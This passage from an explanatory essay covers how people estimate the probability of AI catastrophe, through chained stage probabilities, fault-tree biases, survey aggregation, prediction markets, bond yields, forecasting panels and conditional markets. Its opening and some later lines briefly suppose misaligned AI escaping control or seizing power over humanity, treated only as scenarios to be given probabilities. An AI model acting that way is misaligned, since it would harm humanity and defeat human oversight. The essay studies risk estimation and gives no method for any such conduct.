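| They are unable to defeat humanity | 20% |

The chance that every escape fails is 0.9 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.8, or 2.6 percent.

Bentham's Bulldog knew about the multiple-stage fallacy and denied committing it, since each probability was explicitly conditional on the earlier failures. Harms replies that a person can call probabilities conditional and still fail to update them. If ordinary training has failed to make AI safe, the problem is harder than Bentham's Bulldog expected, which is a reason to expect less from the sophisticated methods as well. If the chance that those methods work falls from 70 to 40 percent, and the chance of a shutdown falls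 from 60 to 40 percent, the final estimate triples to 7.8 percent.

Harms also lists dangers that the chain leaves out, such as one hostile AI among many safe ones, or a gradual loss of human influence without any takeover. Bentham's Bulldog separately estimated the risk of people deliberately misusing AI at 8 percent. Even by Bentham's Bulldog's own estimates, then, 2.6 percent is far too low as a figure for the total danger from AI.

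In mid-2025 another blogger used a different method to reach a 2.76 percent chance of doom. The blogger assigned probabilities to most of eleven claims that would each undermine the case for doom, including 1 percent to the claim that AI can't go far beyond human intelligence and 20 percent to the claim that people can work out how to make superintelligence safe. Together these left a 30.63 percent chance of doom by 2040. The blogger then multiplied this by 0.75 because past predictions of doom had failed, by 0.2 because expert forecasters saw little danger, and by 0.6 because AI developers and governments did not seem alarmed.

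One reader commented that these three factors largely determined the result. They multiply to 0.09, so the final answer can't exceed 9 percent even if the eleven claims make doom certain. Another reader noted that the study behind the 0.2 had sought out forecasters skeptical of AI risk.

The 9 percent ceiling comes from an arithmetic mistake. Factors of this kind, called Bayes factors, should multiply the *odds*, which are the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. A probability of 30.63 percent corresponds to odds of 0.44. Multiplying those odds by 0.09 gives 0.04, or a probability of 3.8 percent.

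Treating the three factors as separate evidence is a more serious error. Forecasters already know that earlier predictions of doom were wrong and that AI companies are pressing ahead, so their estimates presumably reflect both facts. Using only the forecasters' factor gives 8.1 percent. The 0.6 is also harder to justify now that Amodei and many employees of AI companies have publicly voiced alarm.

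### Branches missing from the tree

People also underestimate whatever a list leaves out. *Fault Trees* (Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein, 1978) tested this with the diagrams that safety engineers use to divide a failure into its possible causes. A group of 93 students saw a diagram for a car that won't start, with six named causes and a seventh category, "all other problems". They estimated how many of every 100 failures each one accounted for. Two smaller groups saw diagrams with three of the named causes removed.

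A cause left out of the diagram still occurs in cars, so its share should have moved to "all other problems". The researchers calculated the correct share from the answers of people who saw the full diagram. They repeated the test with professional mechanics, 13 of whom saw the full diagram. Slovic and colleagues report the results.

| Who saw the shortened diagram | Causes removed | "All other" in the full diagram | What it should have become | What people answered |
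|---|---|---|---|---|
| 29 students | Starter, ignition, mischief | 7.8% | 46.8% | 14.0% |
| 26 students | Battery, fuel, engine | 7.8% | 61.1% | 22.7% |
| 16 mechanics | Starter, ignition, mischief | 6.0% | 44.1% | 21.5% |

The first group of students moved only 16 percent of the missing share to "all other problems", and the second moved 28 percent. Both gave the rest to the causes they could still see. The mechanics, who averaged about 15 years of experience, moved 41 percent. Slovic and colleagues describe them as almost as insensitive as the students, which seems a little harsh, although the groups of mechanics were too small to show much of a difference.

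In a second study, people who saw a shortened diagram also thought the car was less likely to fail at all. An incomplete list of routes to an AI catastrophe will therefore tend to make catastrophe look too unlikely, while an incomplete list of ways to avoid it will tend to make it look too likely.

A later experiment, *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, found that this happens mainly because some causes come to mind more easily than others. Vague categories make the problem worse, because people can't tell whether a cause belongs under a named heading or under "other".

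Adding detail to correct the bias can create another one. When Fischhoff and colleagues presented one cause as two branches, people judged it more important. A careful researcher who divides the risk they focus on most into eight subtypes, but leaves other risks whole, may become more worried about it for no good reason.

### What a single number hides

People usually have a range in mind for each stage, even if they write down one number. *'Dissolving' AI Risk* surveyed 42 people interested in the subject about a version of Carlsmith's stages that assumed someone would build advanced AI. Multiplying the average answers gave an 18.7 percent chance of catastrophe.

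The author then simulated 5,000 possible worlds, using a method that Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord had applied to why nobody has seen aliens. For each world, a computer separately picked one person's answer at random for each of the six stages, then multiplied the six answers together. About half of the worlds had a risk below 3 percent, and about 5 percent had a risk of 50 percent or more. The geometric mean of the 5,000 results (the 5,000th root of their product) was about 1.6 percent.

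To see how this happens in a smaller example, suppose there are only two stages and two people, one of whom answers 90 percent to both and the other 10 percent to both. The average answer is 50 percent at each stage, so multiplying the averages gives 25 percent. Picking one person's answer at random for each stage gives four equally likely worlds, with risks of 81, 9, 9 and 1 percent. Three of the four are fairly safe, because one low answer makes the product low even if the other is high. The geometric mean of the four risks is 9 percent.

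The ordinary average of the four risks is still 25 percent, however, and that is the figure to use in an expected value, because someone who has no idea which of the four worlds is real faces a 25 percent chance of catastrophe. The essay's own survey implies a risk of nearly 19 percent from out-of-control AI. The 1.6 percent that the essay presents as the best estimate is the wrong kind of average for calculating an expected value.

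The true figure may be higher, because picking answers at random ignores the correlation between each person's answers. The two people in the example believe the risk is 81 percent and 1 percent respectively, which average 41 percent rather than 25. The same effect may appear in the survey, where respondents' direct estimates of the overall risk averaged 23.2 percent, compared with 18.7 percent from multiplying. For the 14 self-described experts, the figures were 39.1 and 29.6 percent.

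The range helps a person decide what to find out. If the risk is either 81 percent or 1 percent, learning which is right would change their plans far more than refining the average would. In the survey, the experts differed most from everyone else on whether a misbehaving AI could gain enough power to disempower humanity, so evidence on that question would be especially valuable. They put the chance at 76 percent on average, compared with 57 percent for all respondents.

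People also make their ranges too narrow. Slovic and colleagues report that when people gave ranges they were 98 percent sure of, the true value fell outside them 20 to 50 percent of the time.

### Checking a chain of probabilities

The simplest check is to estimate the probabilities of catastrophe and survival separately, each with its own chain. The two results should add up to 100 percent. Carlsmith's 5 percent for catastrophe and Soares's illustrative 22.5 percent for survival add up to 27.5 percent, so someone who found both chains convincing would know that at least one of the estimates was much too low.

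When estimating the probability of each later stage, it helps to imagine that the earlier stages have already happened and ask what that would reveal about the world. If several stages seem to depend on the same factor, such as how competent governments are, the person should put that factor first in the chain and estimate the rest separately for competent and incompetent governments.

The catch-all category also needs checking. A person can list some of the things that belong under "everything else", give each a probability and see whether the total exceeds the original entry. Since splitting a category tends to make it look more important, the person should split the named categories too.

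Finally, the person can redo the estimate with different branches. For example, a chain arranged by technical step could be replaced with one arranged by who makes each decision, or by date. If one version gives 2 percent and the other 15 percent, the choice of branches matters more than any adjustment within them. Ideally, someone who hasn't seen the first version draws the second, because anyone who has just spent an hour with one set of branches will have trouble thinking of what it leaves out.

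## Taking probabilities from markets and forecasters

Someone whose own calculations range from 2 to 15 percent may reasonably want to use someone else's estimate of the background probability. The usual source is an *aggregate forecast*, a single probability formed from many people's judgments by a market, a survey or a forecasting platform. Aggregate forecasts do well on questions about the next few months, such as who will win an election, but they are a much weaker guide to AI catastrophe.

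### How bets become a probability

On a prediction market such as Kalshi, people trade contracts that pay $1 if an event happens and nothing if it doesn't. When a contract costs 30 cents, somebody who thinks the event has a 40 percent chance expects to make 10 cents on each one, so they buy, which pushes the price up. Traders who know more can bet more, while those who are often wrong run out of money. The price therefore reflects information that no single trader has, and people read 30 cents as a probability of about 30 percent.

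Prices can still be wrong for a while. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that a developer at Preseen, a company that builds AI forecasters, turned $35 into $1.94 million on Kalshi in seven months. That would hardly have been possible if the prices had all been right. But each winning bet moved a price closer to the truth. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, asked whether the developer could do it again and was told no, because the AI's earlier bets had already used up the easy profits.

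Pooling judgments also helps when nobody is betting. In 2022 the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament collected forecasts from 169 people. Some were experts in fields such as AI and nuclear weapons, and the others were *superforecasters*, people with an unusually accurate record on short-range questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions whose answers were known by 2025. The median forecast was much more accurate than a typical participant's, by about one standard deviation. But a simple rule that extended existing trends did about as well as the median and better than most individuals.

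By 2026 some of the best forecasters were AI systems. In September an AI won the Metaculus Cup, a four-month forecasting contest, for the first time, and other AIs came second and fifth. *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026) points out that earlier claims that AI had caught up mostly relied on questions whose answers were already known, so an AI might have seen the answers. The cup avoids this problem, but its human entrants are not necessarily the world's best. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports a harder test, in which ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best AIs by 0.26 points per question. Chance could easily explain a gap that small, and the professionals had led by 20 points in the second quarter of 2025.

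A person can buy an AI forecast of nearly professional quality for a few dollars and have it within ten minutes. Nobody knows yet whether AIs are any good at questions that take years to settle, because competent AI forecasters haven't existed long enough.

### Bets that nobody can collect

Nobody could collect on a bet that humanity will go extinct. Suppose a contract pays $1 in 2050 if humanity has died out by then. Even someone certain that this will happen has no reason to hold the contract until 2050. They might buy it for 2 cents, hoping to sell it for 5 when other people become more frightened, but then the price depends on what traders expect other traders to pay.

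Betting on survival doesn't solve the problem. A contract that pays $1 in 2050 if humanity survives is worth the same as a safe bond that pays $1 on the same day, since both pay in every future where anyone can use the money. To put this in symbols, let m be how much a dollar in 2050 is worth to its owner, with m = 0 if everyone is dead, and let S be 1 if humanity survives and 0 if it doesn't. The price of an asset is the average value of m times its payout, so

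price of survival contract ÷ price of bond = E[m × S] ÷ E[m] = 1.

The two averages are equal because the contract and the bond differ only when m is zero, so the ratio is 1 whether the chance of extinction is 1 percent or 90 percent. In *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, Andrews and Farboodi (2025) derive the general rule that the relative price of two assets paying out on the same date depends only on futures in which money still has value.

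A market in human extinction understates the risk because nobody would be alive to collect on it. A market in a smaller disaster can overstate the risk when the disaster is unlikely, because long-dated bets tie up money. Suppose safe bonds pay 4 percent a year and an exchange pays no interest on the money it holds. A trader who is certain that a disaster won't happen within ten years would pay at most 68 cents for a contract that pays $1 if it doesn't, because 68 cents in bonds would grow to $1 anyway. The contract that pays $1 if the disaster does happen could then stay as high as 32 cents without anyone finding it worthwhile to bet the price down.

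Someone who expects extinction could instead take the money first. A skeptic pays them $100 today, and they repay $200 in 2050 if humanity survives. Ignoring ordinary interest, the borrower comes out ahead on average if the chance of extinction by then is above 50 percent. This bet is a loan, and some economists think that interest rates across the economy can reveal what investors expect from AI.

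### The interest-rate argument

Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, argue that real interest rates (interest rates minus inflation) would rise if people expected AI to cause either an economic boom or human extinction. People who expect to be much richer in twenty years have little reason to save now, and may want to borrow against their future wealth. People who expect to be dead in twenty years also have little reason to save. In both cases there is less money to lend, so borrowers pay more.

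In the simplest version of the theory, the real interest rate r is

r = ρ + δ + γg.

Here ρ is people's ordinary impatience, δ is the yearly chance of extinction, g is the expected growth of consumption, and γ measures how quickly extra spending loses value as people get richer. An extra percentage point of yearly extinction risk raises the interest rate by one point, and if γ is 2, an extra point of expected growth raises it by two. Chow and colleagues define a successful AI transformation as one in which the world economy grows by more than 30 percent a year. If investors were confident of that, real interest rates would be in the tens of percent.

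Real interest rates are nowhere near that high. In an earlier version of the argument, Chow and colleagues observed that real rates on 30- to 50-year loans were low, and concluded that either transformative AI was a long way off or markets were badly mistaken. In March 2026, Halperin was still discussing why interest rates did not reflect Silicon Valley's hopes for growth (Mercatus Center, *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI*, 2026).

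Some evidence supports the link between growth and interest rates. In the United States, Britain, Australia and Canada, high real rates on inflation-linked bonds have tended to come before faster growth over the next 10 to 20 years. Chow and colleagues call this correlation only suggestive because the data points overlap, and they add evidence from surveys of expected inflation covering 89 countries. But no economy has ever grown by 30 percent a year for decades, so applying the theory to such growth means extrapolating far beyond the data.

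Economists also dispute whether AI would raise interest rates. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) argues that the effect depends on the kind of growth AI brings. If growth mainly brought more of the same goods, an extra dollar would matter less once people were richer, but if it brought goods that nobody can buy today, such as a cure for aging, people would have good reason to save for them. *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (Maresca, 2025) models a world in which the richest households will control the most AI labor, and the expectation of this raises interest rates substantially. In 2026, Maresca published another model in which AI can lower them.

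Another objection is that few people who expect a catastrophe run up debts. They may prefer to plan for the futures in which they survive, because their savings will matter only in those. This only weakens the argument, since people give survival less weight in their plans as it becomes less likely.

Anyone seeking a background probability faces two further problems. First, δ and g both raise r, so even someone who measured the rate perfectly couldn't tell fear of extinction from hope of a boom. Second, a frightening risk can have a small effect on the rate. A 10 percent chance of extinction, spread evenly over thirty years, is about 0.35 percent a year and would add only about 0.35 percentage points to the rate on a thirty-year loan. Changes in government borrowing or expected inflation could easily hide that.

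### Bond yields around new AI models

Andrews and Farboodi looked at how interest rates change when news about AI arrives, rather than whether they are high. The July 2026 version of their study covers 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model. They measured the *yields* of US government bonds, meaning the yearly return to someone who buys at the current price.

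Yields fell around the releases, by more than 0.1 percentage points on average for some bonds, and stayed lower for about six weeks. The decline usually began two or three weeks before the release, perhaps because some outsiders already had access to the model.

Andrews and Farboodi used a Metaculus forecast of when general AI will arrive to determine which releases were good news about AI progress. The median date moved closer around 17 releases and further away around the other 13. Yields fell by a statistically significant amount only around the releases where the date moved closer.

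Many other things move bond markets, so they tested how often chance would produce changes this large. In one test, they replaced the release dates 5,000 times with random trading days from the same year. In another, they kept the dates but shifted the whole history of yields forward or backward by up to 199 trading days. The table gives the resulting p-values, corrected for the number of bonds they examined. A p-value of 0.04 means that a change this large would appear about 4 percent of the time if releases had no effect.

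| Releases | Test | 15 trading days either side | 30 trading days either side |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 30 | Random dates | 0.039 | 0.132 |
| All 30 | Shifted yields | 0.080 | 0.150 |
| 17 faster | Random dates | 0.007 | 0.040 |
| 17 faster | Shifted yields | 0.030 | 0.120 |
| 13 slower | Random dates | 0.976 | 0.744 |
| 13 slower | Shifted yields | 1.000 | 1.000 |

The evidence is fairly good for the faster releases over the shorter period and weak for all releases over the longer one. In a further test, the releases that brought the Metaculus date forward the most also tended to have the largest falls in yields, with a p-value of 0.003 for the shorter period but 0.441 for the longer. The pattern doesn't depend on any one release. When certain combinations of two or three are left out, yields still fall, but the pattern is no longer statistically significant.

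The fall in yields is awkward for the interest-rate argument, which implies that signs of faster AI progress should *raise* them. In a simple version of that theory with γ equal to 2, the average release corresponds to a fall of 0.049 percentage points in expected annual growth, or of 0.098 points in the yearly chance of an extreme outcome, meaning either extinction or such abundance that money stops mattering. Over 30 releases, the fall in that yearly chance adds up to almost 3 percentage points. It is hard to believe that investors became that much less worried about extinction as they watched AI improve, and Andrews and Farboodi doubt the model's assumptions.

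They discuss several other explanations for the lower yields. In Maresca's second model, AI enriches shareholders, while the people who buy safe bonds come to expect lower earnings and so save more. A similar proposal is that AI makes wealthy people wealthier, and they save much of what they gain, which puts more money into bonds. Either could lower yields even if the economy as a whole is expected to grow faster. Growth from AI might also make the US government more likely to repay its debts. If so, the cost of insuring against a US default should have fallen around the faster releases, but it barely moved.

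Marginal Revolution's *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2025) gave the answer "No" and quoted an earlier version of the study, but Andrews and Farboodi now conclude that investors take the possibility seriously. The later reading seems better, since investors who thought AI unimportant would have no reason to react to it. But a reaction shows a change in investors' views and reveals little about what those views were beforehand. The results are compatible with investors having put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 10 percent, having put it at 0.1 percent, or never having thought about it.

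### What forecasting panels estimate

Panels can forecast extinction directly because, unlike market traders, their members don't need to survive to collect a payout. The most cited figures come from the 2022 tournament, where the median superforecaster put the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 at 0.38 percent and the median domain expert put it at 3 percent. These figures are four years old and depend heavily on how the outcome is defined.

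The tournament counted humanity as extinct if fewer than 5,000 people were left. Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* notes that this is hard to bring about, since people in bunkers or on remote islands would survive even a nuclear war. The medians rose to 2.13 percent for superforecasters and 12 percent for experts when the question was whether AI would kill more than 10 percent of humanity within a five-year period. Neither definition covers an AI that seizes permanent control but leaves most people alive. Samotsvety, a group of forecasters, has put the chance of an AI takeover by 2100 at 25 percent, provided no other catastrophe comes first.

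Better definitions don't remove the disagreement. In 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 11 people worried about AI and 11 skeptics, nine of them superforecasters, for *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk*. The worried group put the probability of an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20 percent, and the skeptics put it at 0.12 percent. The definition of catastrophe included extinction and a collapse of civilization lasting a million years. The median of such a divided group would mostly reflect how many people from each side the organizers had invited.

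The newest large panel is the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which the Forecasting Research Institute surveys regularly. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives the median expert's estimates, from May and June 2026, of the probability that an AI catastrophe kills more than 10 percent of humanity within five years. Experts gave separate estimates for a world where AI is still only a capable assistant in 2030 and for one where it matches or surpasses the best humans by then.

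| Catastrophe by | If AI progress is slow | If AI progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

Anyone who uses this table still has to decide how likely rapid progress is. The panel has leaned toward slow progress. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert expected that by the end of 2026 the best AI would complete software tasks that take a person 3.4 hours, with an 80 percent success rate. Before the survey closed, METR measured a model at 3.1 hours.

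Participants in the 2022 tournament made the same mistake on a larger scale. Superforecasters gave a 2.3 percent chance that AI would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts gave 8.6 percent. AI reached that level in July 2025. Across four measures of AI progress, superforecasters gave an average probability of 9.7 percent to what happened, and experts gave 24.6 percent.

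The Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between participants' accuracy on short-range questions and their views on long-term risk. The forecasters' mistakes about how fast AI improves are therefore little evidence that the experts' higher estimates of extinction are closer to the truth, because forecasters can make those mistakes and still be right about how dangerous AI is. The mistakes are a better reason to give more weight to the rapid column of the newer table, where the risk by 2100 is 10 percent rather than 2 percent.

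Small details of a question can also change what an answer means. The June 2026 survey asked when the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict the *initial* release of an AI system on safety grounds, and the median answer was a 50 percent chance by 2030. On June 12, two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreigners' access to two Anthropic models. The suspension did not count because Anthropic had already released them. One question in an earlier survey by the panel asked what share of panelists would eventually choose each answer, and the Forecasting Research Institute reported the results as if they were probabilities of the events. Its *Introducing LEAP* has since been corrected.

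### Forecasts that include the response

A forecast of catastrophe already accounts for what people will do to prevent it. Some members of the 2026 panel gave low estimates because they expected smaller accidents to lead to protective laws before AI could kill a tenth of humanity. Those estimates depend on people writing and enforcing the laws. A low estimate is therefore no reason to stop working on prevention, just as a low chance that a well-maintained dam will burst is no reason to stop maintaining it.

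*Predictions about catastrophic risks are often self-defeating* argues that publishing a forecast can make it wrong. If climate scientists predict disaster and governments cut emissions in response, the disaster may not happen. If the scientists allow for this response and publish a low probability instead, governments may cut less, making the disaster likely again.

One reader replied that an accurate forecast usually still exists. Let p be the published probability and f(p) the true probability once people have reacted to it. The forecaster needs a value at which p = f(p), and if f changes smoothly, without jumps, there must be at least one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the risk is 40 percent if nobody worries and that it falls by 0.6 points for each point in the published forecast:

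f(p) = 40% − 0.6p.

Publishing a forecast of 40 percent would lower the true risk to 16 percent, and publishing 10 percent would leave it at 34 percent. The accurate forecast is 25 percent, because publishing it would prompt enough work to lower the risk from 40 percent to 25. A reader who sees that forecast and decides the problem is under control is relying on other readers to do that work.

The post recommends making separate forecasts for different responses, such as the chance of catastrophe if governments do nothing and the chance if they regulate strictly. This would show how much of the disagreement about AI risk comes from different expectations about what governments and companies will do. Comparing the forecasts would not by itself measure the effect of regulation, because governments that regulate may differ in other ways from those that don't. Conditional markets have the same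 weakness.

Alexander met a related problem when asking two AI forecasters about a treaty between the United States and China to slow AI, enforced by checks on data centers. One gave it a 1 percent chance and the other 2.2 percent. This was unwelcome news because Alexander's political allies were putting much of their money and energy into campaigning for such a treaty. But the forecasts presumably already allowed for the campaign. The 1 percent forecast would be the same whether the campaign had doubled the chance from 0.5 percent or achieved nothing.

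### Trusting one expert

Alexander didn't defer to the AI forecasters, arguing that they have a track record on elections and wars but not on strange, society-wide events. The argument is reasonable, and the tournament gives it some support because people who knew AI well did better than superforecasters on AI progress. It would be more convincing if Alexander had made it before seeing the forecasters' answer, as Alexander more or less admits.

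Other people defer to an individual who has spent years on the problem. In AI safety that has often been Yudkowsky, and people have long argued about whether this is wise. Yudkowsky has thought about AI risk for longer than almost anyone and developed many of the early arguments for it. Critics reply that being early doesn't prove good judgment about probabilities, since overconfidence can also lead someone to take up an idea early. They point to a series of dramatic predictions, including one Yudkowsky made when young that nanotechnology would probably kill everyone within about a decade. The critic who collected these examples later conceded having picked the ones that came to mind, so they are a poor sample of Yudkowsky's record.

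Defenders say that anyone who breaks new ground will have a mixed record, and that people with spotless records have often avoided bold predictions. They think original thinkers are useful mainly for showing which dangers to take seriously, and that the exact percentages matter less. The two sides are partly talking about different skills. Someone can be excellent at noticing a danger that everyone else has missed but poor at judging whether its probability is 10 or 90 percent. The second skill matters more to someone who needs a number, but there is hardly any evidence about who has it for events like this.

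It also helps to ask whether an expert's probability reflects only their own arguments or has been adjusted toward their colleagues' views. The adjusted number is usually the better guide for a decision, but if everyone adjusts toward everyone else, the group can agree on a figure that few members have worked out for themselves. An outsider who then treats each member's number as independent evidence will overestimate how much evidence there is.

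### Putting a forecast into the engineer's table

The engineer can use a borrowed forecast to check the scenario table. Suppose the engineer takes the 2026 panel's 10 percent chance of catastrophe in a world of rapid progress, and assumes that the panel and the table define catastrophe the same way. The table gives a 20 percent chance that the world is doomed, which alone exceeds the panel's figure. To match the forecast, the engineer could cut the doomed worlds to 2 percent, raise the safe worlds to 68 percent, and leave the contested worlds at 30 percent, with a catastrophe risk of about 27 percent in each.

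The background probability has fallen to 10 percent, but the engineer still averts 3 microdooms, because all of the engineer's effect comes from the contested worlds.

A much lower forecast would affect the estimate more. If the engineer used the superforecasters' 0.38 percent, the risk in the contested worlds could be at most about 1.3 percent. Useful work would then have to remove almost four-fifths of that risk to lower it by one percentage point, so the engineer should reduce the estimate of the work's effect.

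Neither forecast helps with the 1 in 1,000 chance that the engineer's work will be useful, which was the least reliable number in the table. No market or panel has covered that question. An AI forecaster would give an answer in five minutes for about $8, but nobody could ever check whether it was right.

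## Why a conditional market price is not the effect of an action

A conditional market seems to offer what the engineer lacks, an estimate of how much difference an action makes. In such a market, people bet on an outcome, and the exchange refunds every bet unless a stated condition occurs. In one market, people might bet on whether there will be a major AI disaster by 2035 if Congress passes a certain safety law, and in another, on whether there will be one if Congress doesn't pass it. The disaster has to be one that traders would survive, since otherwise they couldn't collect. If the price of a bet on disaster is lower in the market with the law, the law appears to reduce the risk by the difference between the two prices.

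In *Conditional Markets*, a set of slides from 2002, the economist Robin Hanson suggests using conditional market prices to compare the chance of war if the United States moves troops with the chance if it doesn't, and to decide in a similar way whether to dismiss a chief executive. He had proposed the idea in 1999 and later named government by such markets *futarchy*. The slides list a problem called decision selection bias, which arises when the decision-maker responds to something that the price doesn't yet reflect.

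### When the danger leads to the law

Suppose lawmakers will pass the safety law only after a frightening incident, such as an AI system shutting down a hospital network, and even then only half the time. Such incidents are more common in worlds where AI is dangerous. The numbers below are invented.

| What happens | Probability | Chance of a later disaster |
|---|---|---|
| Incident, and the law passes | 10% | 20% |
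| Incident, but no law | 10% | 30% |
| No incident and no law | 80% | 5% |

After an incident, the law lowers the risk from 30 to 20 percent. But most of the worlds without the law are worlds where nothing frightening happened, so the chance of disaster without it is

(0.10 × 30% + 0.80 × 5%) ÷ 0.90 = 7.8%.

The disaster contract therefore trades at 20 cents in the market with the law and about 8 cents in the market without it. Someone who takes the difference as the law's effect will conclude that the law raises the risk by about 12 percentage points, when it lowers the risk by 10 points in the only worlds where Congress would pass it. The traders have correctly priced P(disaster | law), but a lawmaker needs P(disaster | do(law)), just as the driver with the windshield wipers did.

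The blog post *Prediction market does not imply causation* (Dynomight, 2022) makes this argument with a climate treaty that voters demand only once emissions have risen, and then with a real case. Traders on Manifold, a website where people bet play money, put the chance of someone launching a nuclear weapon in 2022 at 18 percent if NATO declared a no-fly zone over Ukraine. Other markets gave a 5 percent chance of a no-fly zone and a 6 percent chance of a launch overall. The chance of both was therefore 0.05 × 0.18, or 0.9 percent, which leaves 5.1 percent for a launch without a no-fly zone. Dividing by the 95 percent chance of no declaration gives a 5.4 percent chance of a launch if no zone was declared. By these prices, a launch was more than three times as likely with a no-fly zone as without one, which fits two explanations. A no-fly zone might lead to a launch because NATO and Russian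 planes would clash, or a declaration could reveal that NATO's leaders were more aggressive than people had thought and likely to send tanks as well.

Careful timing removes part of the problem. If the market covers a law passed next month and a disaster years later, the disaster can't have caused the law. Something else can still cause both, such as an alarming test result that only officials have seen.

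The bias can also exaggerate the benefits of a law that works. In an example from *conditional prediction markets are evidential not causal* (2024), a law is equally likely to raise the chance of some event by 3 or by 5 percentage points, and the president will sign it only if a study finds that the effect is 5. The conditional prices then differ by 5 points, but someone who signed the law without waiting for the study should expect an effect of 4 points.

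### The coin market

In June 2025 Dynomight described a thought experiment in which conditional prices rank two options in the wrong order, and a Manifold user, Bolton Bailey, turned it into a real market. Coin A lands heads 60 percent of the time. Coin B has a 59 percent chance of being a coin that always lands heads and a 41 percent chance of being one that always lands tails. Twenty-four hours before trading ends, everyone learns which side coin B always lands on. The coin with the higher price is then flipped, and each contract on it pays $1 if it lands heads. People who bet on the other coin get their money back.

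Before the announcement, coin A was slightly more likely than coin B to land heads. But traders soon pushed coin B's price to about 90 cents, according to the Manifold newsletter *Manifold becomes a battleground for a long-standing debate*.

They did so because a refund protects buyers of coin B when the news is bad. Let M be the price of a coin B contract, and let q be the chance that the B market is cancelled if the coin is always-tails. A buyer faces three possibilities:

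- Coin B is always-heads (probability 0.59). Its price rises after the announcement, it wins the flip, and the buyer receives $1.
- Coin B is always-tails and its market is cancelled (probability 0.41q). The buyer gets M back.
- Coin B is always-tails but wins the flip anyway (probability 0.41(1 − q)). The buyer gets nothing.

At the break-even price, what the buyer pays equals what they receive on average:

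M = 0.59 + 0.41qM, so M = 0.59 / (1 − 0.41q).

Without any chance of a refund, the contract is worth 59 cents. If a refund is certain whenever the coin is always-tails, it is worth $1. A price of 90 cents implies that q is about 84 percent. Coin B's price exceeds coin A's once q is above about 4 percent, so even a slight chance of a refund reverses the ranking. The formula also gives the probability that coin B lands heads *given that it is selected for the flip*. The price of 90 cents was a reasonable estimate of that probability, but nobody should use that probability to choose between the coins.

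The 84 percent figure is rough because it is based on the assumption that traders calculated the break-even price and had no other reason to buy. Some of them presumably knew what Dynomight had predicted, and a few enthusiasts can move the price in a small play-money market. The result is good evidence that traders notice refunds and will pay more because of them, but it is almost no help in estimating the size of the bias in a market on a real law.

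Bailey's rules also led to a sensible final choice. Once everyone knows what coin B is, choosing the higher-priced coin produces heads about 84 percent of the time (59 percent, plus 60 percent of the other 41), which is better than always choosing the same coin. The earlier price would mislead only someone who acted on it before coin B was known.

Dynomight therefore proposed a version in which the choice can come at any time. A random number from 1 to 30 is drawn each day. A 1 ends trading, a 2 reveals what coin B is, and any other number changes nothing. Trading is as likely to end before the announcement as after it, so q is one half and the break-even price of coin B is 74 cents. Half the time, the market picks coin B before anyone knows what it is, even though coin A is better. Here the mistake lowers the chance of heads by only one percentage point, but the loss could be much larger.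 Under the same rules, a coin with just a 45 percent chance of being always-heads would trade at 62 cents and still beat coin A.

### Hanson's reply

Hanson, in *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*, agrees that the price of coin B is badly biased in both versions. He attributes the bias to information that arrives after the price forms but before the decision. If no information can arrive in that interval, the refund no longer protects anyone. A trader who pays 74 cents for coin B a moment before the flip gets a contract worth 59 cents, so traders will sell and push the price down.

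Hanson therefore recommends announcing that a decision is coming just before making it, and letting people with the decision makers' information trade in the market. If nobody knows when the decision will come, a new market could open before each possible decision time, with coin A, coin B and waiting as the options.

Hanson also thinks the bias seldom changes which option looks best. *Decision Selection Bias* gives an example in which a board knows exactly what a company would be worth with and without its chief executive, while traders know only the range of possibilities. The conditional price is higher if the executive stays, even though dismissal would be the better choice based on the traders' own information. Hanson built this example as a worst case, and reports that such reversals are rare when the two values are related in other ways. This is somewhat reassuring for a board that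 only has to choose, but a person estimating the effect of their own action also needs to know its size, which the bias can distort without changing the ranking.

The Manifold newsletter compares the coin market to gerrymandering, a real defect in a system that can still work. It argues that the experiment needed unrealistic conditions, including exactly known odds and a scheduled announcement before trading ended. The announcement seems less artificial than the newsletter suggests, because test results and accidents keep arriving between a forecast about AI and a vote in Congress, and officials may see them before traders do. The newsletter also reports that Manifold's traders used conditional markets to choose moves in rock-paper-scissors and beat their opponent 4–3, but someone choosing moves at random would win half of all such matches.

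Critics also object that letting the market decide doesn't remove the bias, because the market's decision reveals what traders know. Suppose traders expect the market to approve an emergency halt to AI training only if people inside the companies are frightened. Approval would then be bad news, so a bet on a good outcome after approval would be worth less, even if the halt would help. Deciding immediately after the prices settle should reduce this problem, since both prices would already reflect much of what insiders know. Nobody knows how well this would work with real traders, and Hanson hopes to find out with laboratory experiments.

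In January 2026, Alexander proposed another solution in *Mantic Monday*, betting on what the conditional prices will be on the eve of the decision. In his example, the economy grows 3 points more under Democrats than under Republicans, whatever else happens. There is also a 25 percent chance that somebody strikes oil, which would enrich the country and help the Republicans win. Today's conditional prices show a gap of only 1.44 points, because Republicans tend to win when times are good. By the eve of the election, everyone will know whether anyone has struck oil, and the gap will be 3 points either way. People betting now on those later prices should therefore also arrive at 3 points.

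The proposal works when traders know everything relevant just before the decision. Alexander concedes that it could fail if voters act on something traders can't see, such as how well their own households are doing. It would also work poorly for the safety law in the earlier example. If the law can pass only after an incident, then when there hasn't been one, every bet on what happens after the law passes will be refunded, so nobody has a reason to correct the price.

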